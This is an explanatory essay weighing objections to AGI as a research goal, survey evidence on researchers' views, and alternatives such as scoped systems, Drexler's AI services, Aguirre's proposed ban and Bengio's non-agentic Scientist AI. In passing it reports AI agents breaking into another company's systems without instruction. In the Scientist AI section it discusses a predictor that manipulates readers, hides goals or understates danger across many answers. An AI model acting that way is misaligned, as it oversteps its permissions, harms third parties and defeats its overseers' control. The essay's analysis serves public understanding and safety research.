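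Revenue can also overstate the benefit. Acemoglu points out that people may pay for uses of AI that leave them worse off, such as manipulative social media. A bank that buys an AI system to defend itself against other AI systems adds to its supplier's revenue, but the bank would have been just as safe if neither side had the technology. Prices also leave out harm to people who aren't customers, such as the Memphis residents who complained about fumes from xAI's turbines.

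A company that buys a coding assistant wants working code, and it may not care whether the assistant can also write poetry or whether its maker ever reaches AGI. Defenders of AGI can answer that the pursuit of generality produced the best coding assistants, which grew out of general models. That is a good defence of general models as a method, but neither it nor the sales of coding assistants show that developers should keep going until a machine can do most people's jobs.

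Investors' losses wouldn't prove the critics right either. Many British investors lost their savings in the railway mania of the 1840s, but some of the lines they paid for still carry passengers. An AI crash would probably leave less behind, because chips become obsolete within a few years. The power lines, buildings and research would remain useful, though.

Profits do less to answer Brynjolfsson's objection than the others, since a company could become extremely profitable by replacing its customers' workers. He would have less reason to worry about the Turing Trap if translators and programmers earned more as the machines improved, and retained enough bargaining power to keep those gains.

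## Can the objections be held together?

Profits from replacing workers would weaken the objection that pursuing AGI is wasteful but strengthen Erik Brynjolfsson's objection. Anyone who holds several objections has to check whether they contradict each other and whether they all support the same action.

The table sorts the objections by the kind of reason behind them. "Cultural" covers both the comparison with religion and the complaint about the builders' values.

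| Objection | What it claims | Does it need AGI to be possible? | What would refute it | What remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | AGI is too vague to guide research | No | A shared definition that researchers use | More specific goals |
| Cultural | People pursue AGI out of misplaced faith or a narrow set of values | No | Builders who admit failed forecasts and let outsiders help set priorities | A wider choice of who decides |
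| Moral | Building AGI would wrong people even if it worked | Mostly yes | Public consent, and good grounds to expect that people keep control | A ban, a delay or strict conditions |
| Technical | Present methods won't produce AGI | No | A machine built by those methods that does it | Different methods |
| Economic | The promise of AGI enriches a few people and diverts money from better uses | No, except for the fear that machines will replace most workers | Gains that reach workers and beat the alternatives | Investment in tools that extend what people can do |

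The objections conflict more in their remedies than in their claims. If Yann LeCun is right that language models are the wrong route to AGI, the remedy is to find a better route, but anyone who thinks it would be wrong to build AGI should hope that he doesn't find one.

### If AGI arrives next year

Suppose that in 2027 a company launches a system that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, costs little to run and does what the company intended.

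If someone built AGI, the claim that nobody can build it would be false. If the system were a language model, LeCun and Gary Marcus would also have been wrong about how to build it. People might still argue over whether to call it AGI, as they did with GPT-6 Astra, but the argument would matter less once employers could see what the system did.

If artificial general intelligence were built and worked as intended, the believers' forecast would have come true, so there would be little point in explaining it as wishful thinking. The charge of idolatry would be more pressing, because people are more likely to trust a machine too much if it is nearly always right. The builders' values would matter more too, because a system that works as intended does what its owners intend, even if the owner is a company with bad priorities.

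The thought experiment rules out a machine with goals of its own, so that moral objection no longer applies, but the objection about consent still does. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered the case of Anna Mohr, who had agreed to surgery on her right ear. While she was unconscious, her surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The court accepted that he had operated skilfully but held that doing so without her permission was still battery. A company that risked everyone's future without permission and succeeded would be in a similar position. Worries about concentrated power, or about a government that no longer needs its citizens, would become urgent. The machine might also suffer, even if it did its job perfectly.

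If an AGI started curing diseases, the charge of waste would be hard to defend, but Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, in which workers lose the power to demand a share of the gains, would be at its most dangerous.

### If AGI never arrives

Suppose developers try to build artificial general intelligence for fifty years and never succeed. Their systems write excellent code and prove hard theorems, but can't learn an unfamiliar job or run a long project without help.

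The technical sceptics would be right, though perhaps not for the reasons they gave. Most of the moral objections would no longer apply, since no machine would make nearly everyone unnecessary. Some of the danger would remain, because a system can help someone design a pathogen without being good at other kinds of work. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when few people thought that AGI existed.

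Even if AGI never followed, the money would not all have been wasted if the companies had produced something useful along the way, such as coding assistants that customers gladly paid for. But a critic could still ask what the same engineers would have achieved in fifty years of work on malaria or batteries.

People also make decisions now because they expect AGI, and those decisions can turn out badly if AGI doesn't come. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Medical schools ignored him, and in 2025 many American and British hospitals were still short of radiologists. Salvaggio (2025) gives a larger example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. Some people, like Eric Schmidt, count on future AI to solve the climate crisis, but if it never does, the emissions from today's data centres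 will still be in the atmosphere.

Both experiments leave two objections almost intact. One is that a few people are choosing a goal on behalf of everyone else. The other is that pursuing the goal does harm along the way. Residents of Memphis, for example, breathe the fumes from xAI's turbines whatever the data centre eventually produces.

### Can AGI be both impossible and dangerous?

Supporters of AGI sometimes accuse critics of contradicting themselves, by saying that AGI can't be built and also that it will ruin us. Whether they do depends on which of these claims they make:

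1. Nobody can build AGI.
2. AGI will do great harm.
3. Trying to build AGI does great harm.

The first objection, that AGI can't be built, contradicts the second, that it will hurt people, because a machine that never exists can't hurt anyone. But the first is compatible with the third, that trying to build AGI does harm, because pursuing an impossible goal can still harm people. For example, several emperors of China's Tang dynasty probably died from taking elixirs of immortality, which often contained mercury.

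Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper on AGI's six "traps", combines the first and third claims in a milder form. He thinks that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that aiming at it already distorts research and policy. For example, he points out that labour unions have had little say in a project that is supposed to transform labour, a complaint that would be just as valid if AGI were a year away.

A critic who is unsure whether AGI is possible can worry about both outcomes. If she gives it a 10% chance, she can oppose the spending because the effort will probably fail, and still demand safety rules because it might succeed. Similarly, people buy fire insurance without expecting their houses to burn down.

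The accusation of inconsistency also tends to treat different people as one critic. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while Timnit Gebru thinks such fears distract from harm that companies are doing now. Their disagreement doesn't make either of them inconsistent.

The objection that AI is too unreliable to do people's jobs is harder to combine with the objection that it will take those jobs. Both can be true, because an employer can replace people with a machine that does the job badly. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it was closing its telephone helpline and pointed people to a chatbot called Tessa. The charity soon withdrew Tessa, after a user reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. But the charity noticed the problem, and many employers would too. A critic who predicts that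 machines will permanently replace nearly everyone therefore has to expect them to become fairly good.

A critic who cites harm from the pursuit of AGI as an objection to the goal has to show that the goal itself encourages the harm. xAI, for example, could run its data centre on cleaner power and still aim at AGI. Salvaggio tries to show such a link with generality debt, the trap of leaving hard decisions to a future general machine. The link is plausible for climate policy, although governments were putting off climate decisions long before anyone cited AGI as a reason to wait.

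### Critihype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, makes a different complaint, that some critics accept exaggerated claims about a technology and turn them into warnings. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype", now often written "critihype", for this kind of criticism. These critics agree with the technology's promoters that it will bring enormous change, but they predict harm instead of benefit.

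Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta. The company tells investors that its technology is extremely effective at getting people to buy things, and Doctorow mockingly calls this technology a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn the public that Meta can control their minds have believed the company's sales pitch and are repeating it. The advertisements may work only modestly, and the real problem may be how much Meta knows about its users.

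Vinsel borrows a related phrase, "wishful worries", from the historian David Brock. These are problems it would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually face. For instance, worrying about how the rich will use designer babies assumes that somebody knows how to design a baby.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to fears of AI catastrophe. It suggests that fear attracts investors as well as hope does, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. AAAI (2025), a panel report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that companies benefit from claims that their technology will end humanity. This doubt is reasonable, since airlines don't advertise the danger of crashes. But a company may still gain if legislators think that only its experts understand the danger.

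Showing that a warning is critihype requires showing that the claims behind it are exaggerated. In 2023 it might have sounded like critihype to warn that a company's AI agents would break into another company's systems without being told to, but three years later this was in the news. The term is more useful as a reminder that critics should judge what a machine can do by independent tests, not by a launch event. This applies equally to critics who say that AI is about to abolish office work.

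Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which can't be causing much harm because hardly anyone uses them yet. On his advice, a researcher who cares about injured workers would start in a warehouse rather than with a video of a humanoid robot. This is sensible when society can correct its mistakes, but much riskier if some mistakes are irreversible, because people may not survive the harm to study it.

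### Present harms against future catastrophe

The two groups of critics clashed most openly in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. To support its claim that AI could pose profound risks, the letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". That paper had argued that large language models string together likely words without understanding them, use a lot of energy, and repeat the prejudices in their training data.

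Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that would help people recognise synthetic media. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter ignored three harms already happening:

- Companies exploit workers and take people's data to make products that enrich a few.
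- Synthetic media spread prejudice and make it harder to find reliable information.
- Power is moving into the hands of a small number of people.

They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society needs time to "adapt" to AI, because it implies that the technology's direction is settled and everyone else must adjust.

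Their reply was partly unfair. The letter asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all jobs, and said unelected technology leaders shouldn't make such decisions. These concerns are close to the second and third harms. But the letter said nothing about the people who label data for low wages or the writers whose work companies had used, and a six-month pause on bigger models would not have helped either group.

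Other critics questioned the signatories' motives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that some accused them of trying to "moat out" competitors with rules that only established companies could afford to follow. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a second statement that year, which compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, "openly regulatory interference". This suspicion was reasonable about Sam Altman, who was running OpenAI when he signed the second statement, but it doesn't explain why university researchers with nothing to sell also signed.

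AAAI traces the split to the history of the field. After several AI winters that followed broken promises, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did it instead. Academic researchers who worried about AI mostly studied harms they could already observe, such as discrimination. The panel calls the usual division between "ethics" and "safety" misleading, because AI can be unsafe today and building a machine likely to wipe out humanity would be unethical.

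The practical question is whether worrying about catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the pause letter, denies that society has to choose between them. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he responds to people who reject warnings about catastrophe, including those who fear that the warnings crowd out other concerns. Some evidence supports him. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Members of the public can hold both worries without giving anything up, but a foundation with one grant to give has to choose between projects, and the experiments didn't test how funders or legislators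 behave.

The two camps have sometimes worked together. Before their quarrel of 2023, both opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring them together, drew 700 people to its first conference. That summer groups from both camps opposed a proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Statement on Superintelligence, published that October, attracted an even wider range of signatories.

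In AAAI's survey, 55.63% of respondents to the questions on ethics and safety said that the two communities should coordinate more. Nearly all the percentages in that chapter are consistent with 160 respondents, so this majority was probably 89 people.

The camps can sign a letter against the present race to build AGI more easily than they can agree on what should replace it. Someone who fears that terrorists will misuse AI may want governments to license a few closely guarded developers, while someone who fears concentrated power may want anyone to be able to download the best models.

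### Who holds which objection?

AAAI surveyed its research community while the panel was working, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It received 475 responses, 67% from academia and 19% from companies. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half worked in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the AGI results may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

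Of the researchers asked about priorities, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23% preferred the reverse. This is the best evidence that researchers don't want AGI to be the field's main goal. But someone could choose the first option and still want AGI very much. Hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and OpenAI would say that it is pursuing both goals.

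On the technical question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio cites this figure to show that most researchers don't think AGI is imminent, but the question was about the method, not the date. A researcher who expected a new method to succeed within two years could have given the same answer.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the condition as being able to *fully control* the systems, which is much stricter. The 70% therefore doesn't show that researchers oppose every kind of pause. Someone might reject a halt that lasts until control is complete, which could mean forever, and still support one that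 lasts until developers have passed certain tests. The Decoder also reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops, so far more respondents were worried about who controls AGI than wanted to stop working on it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes the panel's summary of the answers as "cautious yet forward-moving".

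In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey in which few experts had heard of instrumental convergence, Field (2025) also asked the 111 experts when people should build AGI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| When should we build AGI? | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% |
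| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% |
| Never | 7% |

About half of these experts didn't want AGI soon, but very few rejected it outright. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI earlier, and those who expected it to act like an independent agent were more cautious. People who wanted AGI soon were also more likely to think that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the 7% who answered "never" were about eight people.

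The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026, although its answers date from June and July 2024. It covers 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, of whom 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. This is compatible with the AAAI result on scaling if many researchers think that present methods will fail but other methods will work.

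O'Donovan and colleagues also asked what one thing about AI worried people most. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology. But the 3% excludes worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%), which the survey counted separately. The four groups total about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two groups. The question also didn't capture people's lesser worries. In a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reported in *Measuring the Machine*, 36% thought that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible.

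The survey answers are also relevant to the charge of contradiction, because few respondents both doubted AGI and named its dangers as their main worry. Among researchers who denied that AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry and only 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who thought it inevitable, 2% named hype and 5% named existential risk or alignment.

All these surveys predate GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so researchers may since have changed their minds about scaling in particular.

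### Accepting the goal but not the speed

In 2026 some of the people building AGI began to object to their own pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry" and proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators should work inside AI companies.
2. The companies should coordinate how fast they advance.
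3. Governments should cooperate worldwide.

The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" also objects to the speed of development without rejecting the goal.

According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can slow down alone, but not that it will keep doing so when a competitor is about to overtake it. Amodei's second step is meant for that situation, but it also revives the suspicion of 2023, because the leading companies would agree among themselves how fast anyone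 may go.

Amodei's proposals answer some objections better than others. Evaluators inside a company can catch dangerous behaviour before launch, and a slower pace gives workers and legislators more time to prepare. Neither gives the public a vote on whether to build AGI. A critic who thinks AGI would leave most people powerless could support all three steps, but only to gain time for persuading governments to stop.

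## What could AI research aim at instead?

Some critics of AGI as a goal want the field to change how it chooses its goals. Others want researchers to build powerful AI without the features these critics consider dangerous.

### Many goals, chosen by more people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who described the six traps, recommend that the field do three things:

- State highly specific goals, so that people can judge whether a goal is worth having and whether a system meets it.
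- Pursue many goals at once, by several routes.
- Let more people help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people whom the results will affect and the workers who label training data.

In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, the paper's co-author Margaret Mitchell gives the example of a company she once worked for, which made assistive technology and aimed to assist people, not to reach AGI. If such a company made a device that speaks for people who have lost their voices, it could aim to double the number of words a user can say in a minute without increasing errors, which is more specific than "better communication". Users might then object that they care more about sounding like themselves, which the engineers might never have guessed.

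Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest spreading computing power more evenly among many research goals, but the best language models needed enormous amounts of it in one place. A field that had divided its computers among a hundred projects might not have produced any of those models, though it might have found something better.

Their fallback aim, supporting and benefiting human beings, is much less specific. OpenAI could adopt it without changing anything, because its mission is already to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

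### Well-scoped systems

AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind made to predict the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example of the well-scoped systems that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres recommend. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

Researchers test programs that predict protein shapes in a competition called CASP. The organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold also gives a confidence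 score for each part of a shape, so biologists know which parts to treat with caution.

AlphaFold's final training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which is tiny by the standards of language models. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. Most fields have no such collection, so a developer can't simply build a similar system for depression or urban planning.

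Medicine has other successes of this kind. The AI Now Institute, a harsh critic of the AGI industry, credits image-classifying networks with advances in cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists using software that rated the risk in each breast scan found 20% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. They also did 44% fewer readings, because most scans went to one radiologist and only the riskiest went to two.

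A narrow scope makes a system easier to test but doesn't stop people from misusing it. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed one setting in a program that designed medicines, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

### Machines that work with people

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) proposes that technology should complement what people do, help them take part in decisions, and develop through many decentralised projects that build on one another. It objects to building machines that instead compete with people, operate without them and answer to a small group of engineers.

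The argument for complementing people is partly economic. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine that does the same job costs $49,000, replacing the worker saves only $1,000, and the worker loses a job. Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that automation raises productivity only if machines are significantly cheaper or better than people. Like Erik Brynjolfsson, he would rather have AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before.

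Siddarth and colleagues call AlphaFold a "canonical illustration" of their approach, because it does something people are bad at and helps medical researchers in their work. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI. A company can evidently pursue AGI and still make complementary tools, and that pursuit may help to pay for them.

Their main example of participation is Taiwan, where they say more than half of the country's 24 million citizens have used two government-linked platforms for public consultation. When Uber's arrival caused a dispute with taxi drivers, one of these platforms, vTaiwan, used software that let people vote on one another's short statements but not reply to them. The software grouped people by how they voted and picked out statements that had support in every group. Officials then used these statements in drafting new rules, so people still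 made the decision.

Siddarth and colleagues admit that their alternative "resists pithy definition" and that they have no measure of its overall impact. They can reply that they are describing a variety of projects, so a single definition would defeat the purpose. But a funder who can support only one project still needs a way to choose among them.

A tool that complements workers can turn into one that replaces them. In 2021, some proponents of complementarity listed Copilot, which suggested code while a programmer typed, as a step in the right direction. Five years later, coding systems can work alone for hours. Anyone who adopts complementarity as a goal has to keep checking whether a tool still meets it.

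### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes an alternative to the common idea of superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals. His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of systems that each perform tasks such as translation. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could become as capable as a superintelligence without depending on any single agent (a system that acts in the world to achieve goals).

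Suppose a city wants a bridge. One service drafts designs, another looks for flaws, a third estimates the cost, and officials choose. The first service's task ends when it has produced the drafts, and does not include getting the bridge built.

This would make a bad design easier to catch, but it wouldn't protect the engineers' jobs. A collection of services that could do nearly all valuable work would have much the same economic effect as AGI. Drexler doesn't claim that it would be safe, and warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and empower bad actors.

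He also argues that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. That may be true for society, but an owner might disagree, because someone who wants to make money with as little effort as possible would pay for a machine that finds opportunities itself. Language models have made such a machine easier to build, because a developer can take the same general model that translates and summarises, give it tools and a goal, and let it run.

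### Banning a combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a legal limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely good at predicting protein structures but is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would let developers build powerful tools like these, under safety rules that get stricter as the risk rises, and would bar systems with all three properties.

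Intelligence is hard to measure for legal purposes, so Aguirre also proposes limits on computing power. Developers could use at most 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which would help governments track the chips. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems liable for harm even if nobody could prove negligence.

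A ban on AGI needs a clearer definition than a company mission does, because companies will build systems that fall just short of what the ban prohibits. Critics who say that nobody can define AGI would therefore have trouble outlawing it. Limits on computing power are precise but become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a banned model with 1/64 of the computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

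Some existing products might also fall under the ban. GPT-6 Astra arguably has all three properties already, so a strict regulator might have to withdraw it.

### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that understands the world but has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call their design "Scientist AI". One part proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They want people to use it for research, for checking what other AI systems propose to do, and eventually for building superintelligence more safely. Scientist AI is therefore an alternative to AGI agents, but some of its supporters may still want superintelligence.

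Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how to train one part of the system, the predictor:

1. Developers convert the training text into statements that separate "someone claimed that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe". The predictor treats the claim as evidence to explain, so it has less reason to imitate the person who made it.
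2. They train the predictor to estimate the probability of a statement, given the evidence. They never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, because this could teach it to manipulate them.
3. Separate code asks the predictor how likely harm is if the system releases an answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. If releasing the answer adds too much risk, the system withholds it.

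The third step compares odds on a logarithmic scale. The system withholds an answer if

ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) > α

where α is a limit that people choose. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it answers. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 99, so the difference is about 2.3. With α set at 1, the system would stay silent.

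The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to do so 20 times, with an independent one-in-ten chance each time, the probability would be 1 in 10²⁰. The proof doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that dangerous predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them. It also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, such as a mistaken belief about a virus that could produce 20 falsely reassuring answers at once.

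The first training step is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues state what the conversion has to achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs the research, describes the result in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

People could also turn the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a user could ask the predictor how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A programmer could automate that loop. LawZero is researching ways to extend the system into agents, which its current safety argument doesn't cover.

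### Vagueness, power and catastrophe

The table tests each proposal against three of the main objections to AGI.

| Proposal | Is it clear enough to aim at? | Does it spread power? | Does it prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many specific goals | Yes, for each goal | Only if funders share control | No, since AGI could remain one of the goals |
| Well-scoped systems | Yes | No, a government can use face recognition to track its opponents | It makes runaway machines unlikely but allows misuse |
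| Cooperation with people | Only partly | Yes, this is one of its main purposes | It helps by keeping people involved |
| AI services | Yes, for each service | No, one company could own them all | It helps, but people could assemble agents from the services |
| Aguirre's ban | Yes, if legislators can draw the line | It stops anyone from owning AGI but gives regulators great power | Yes, if governments enforce it everywhere |
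| Scientist AI | Yes, mathematically | Not by itself | It addresses hidden goals but not misuse |

Aguirre's proposal is the only one that would bind a company that disagreed with it. The others depend on developers choosing a different path, which they are less likely to do if general systems work better.

### Do specialised systems still win?

General models have overtaken specialised ones in several fields. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

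The case for specialised AI is less clear-cut in drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI software built for this purpose to look for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One program suggested a protein to target, and another designed molecules to block it. The company says it had a candidate ready for further safety testing within 18 months, for about $2.6 million. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Only 18 people took that dose, so larger trials are needed to show whether the drug, rentosertib, works.

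In 2025, the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a system built on general language models. Robin searched the scientific literature for ways to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, then proposed drugs to test and analysed the results. People did the laboratory work. Robin picked ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris. The project took about two and a half months and didn't test the drug on patients.

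The specialised approach produced a new molecule and got it into patients, though Insilico had started years earlier. The general approach was quicker but found only a possible new use for an old drug. Robin also ran on models much weaker than Astra, so the comparison may understate what general models can do now.

Their costs are hard to compare. Insilico's $2.6 million doesn't include the clinical trials or the years spent developing its software. FutureHouse didn't have to train the language models it used, which would have cost far more. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million, though many users share that cost. For a researcher with one question, a general model will often be cheaper, even if it cost more to create.

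Researchers can also combine general and specialised systems. A general model can read the literature and then run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. This weakens both the case for building only specialised systems and the claim that AGI has to replace them.

### Generality that nobody asked for

Developers may get generality without aiming for it. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, it removed most web pages that weren't in English, but the model still learned to translate a little French from the small amount left in the data. A company that wants a good legal assistant has to train a model on broad knowledge of language and human affairs, and that model may also be able to write software.

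Not every kind of training produces general abilities. AlphaFold learned only from data about proteins and did not pick up unrelated skills such as writing. Systems trained on text about every subject are the most likely to gain abilities beyond their intended purpose, so developers who want to keep them narrow have to restrict what they can do after training and test whether the restrictions hold.

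### Giving up the goal alone

A company that abandoned AGI might lose customers to one that didn't. If buyers prefer one assistant that can do everything, the company still pursuing AGI would earn more, buy more chips and pull further ahead. Bengio and colleagues accept this in their 2025 paper and argue that only global coordination can end such a race.

LawZero has raised a little over $35 million in total, about as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest every 25 minutes in 2026. LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources that will help it train its system at scale, but the donor, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips used in the AGI race.

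Bengio and colleagues hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can provide many of the same benefits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a precedent. Chemical companies became more willing to accept a phase-out once they expected to sell substitutes. But those substitutes still kept fridges cold, whereas a predictor that never acts can't do much of the work companies want AGI to do.
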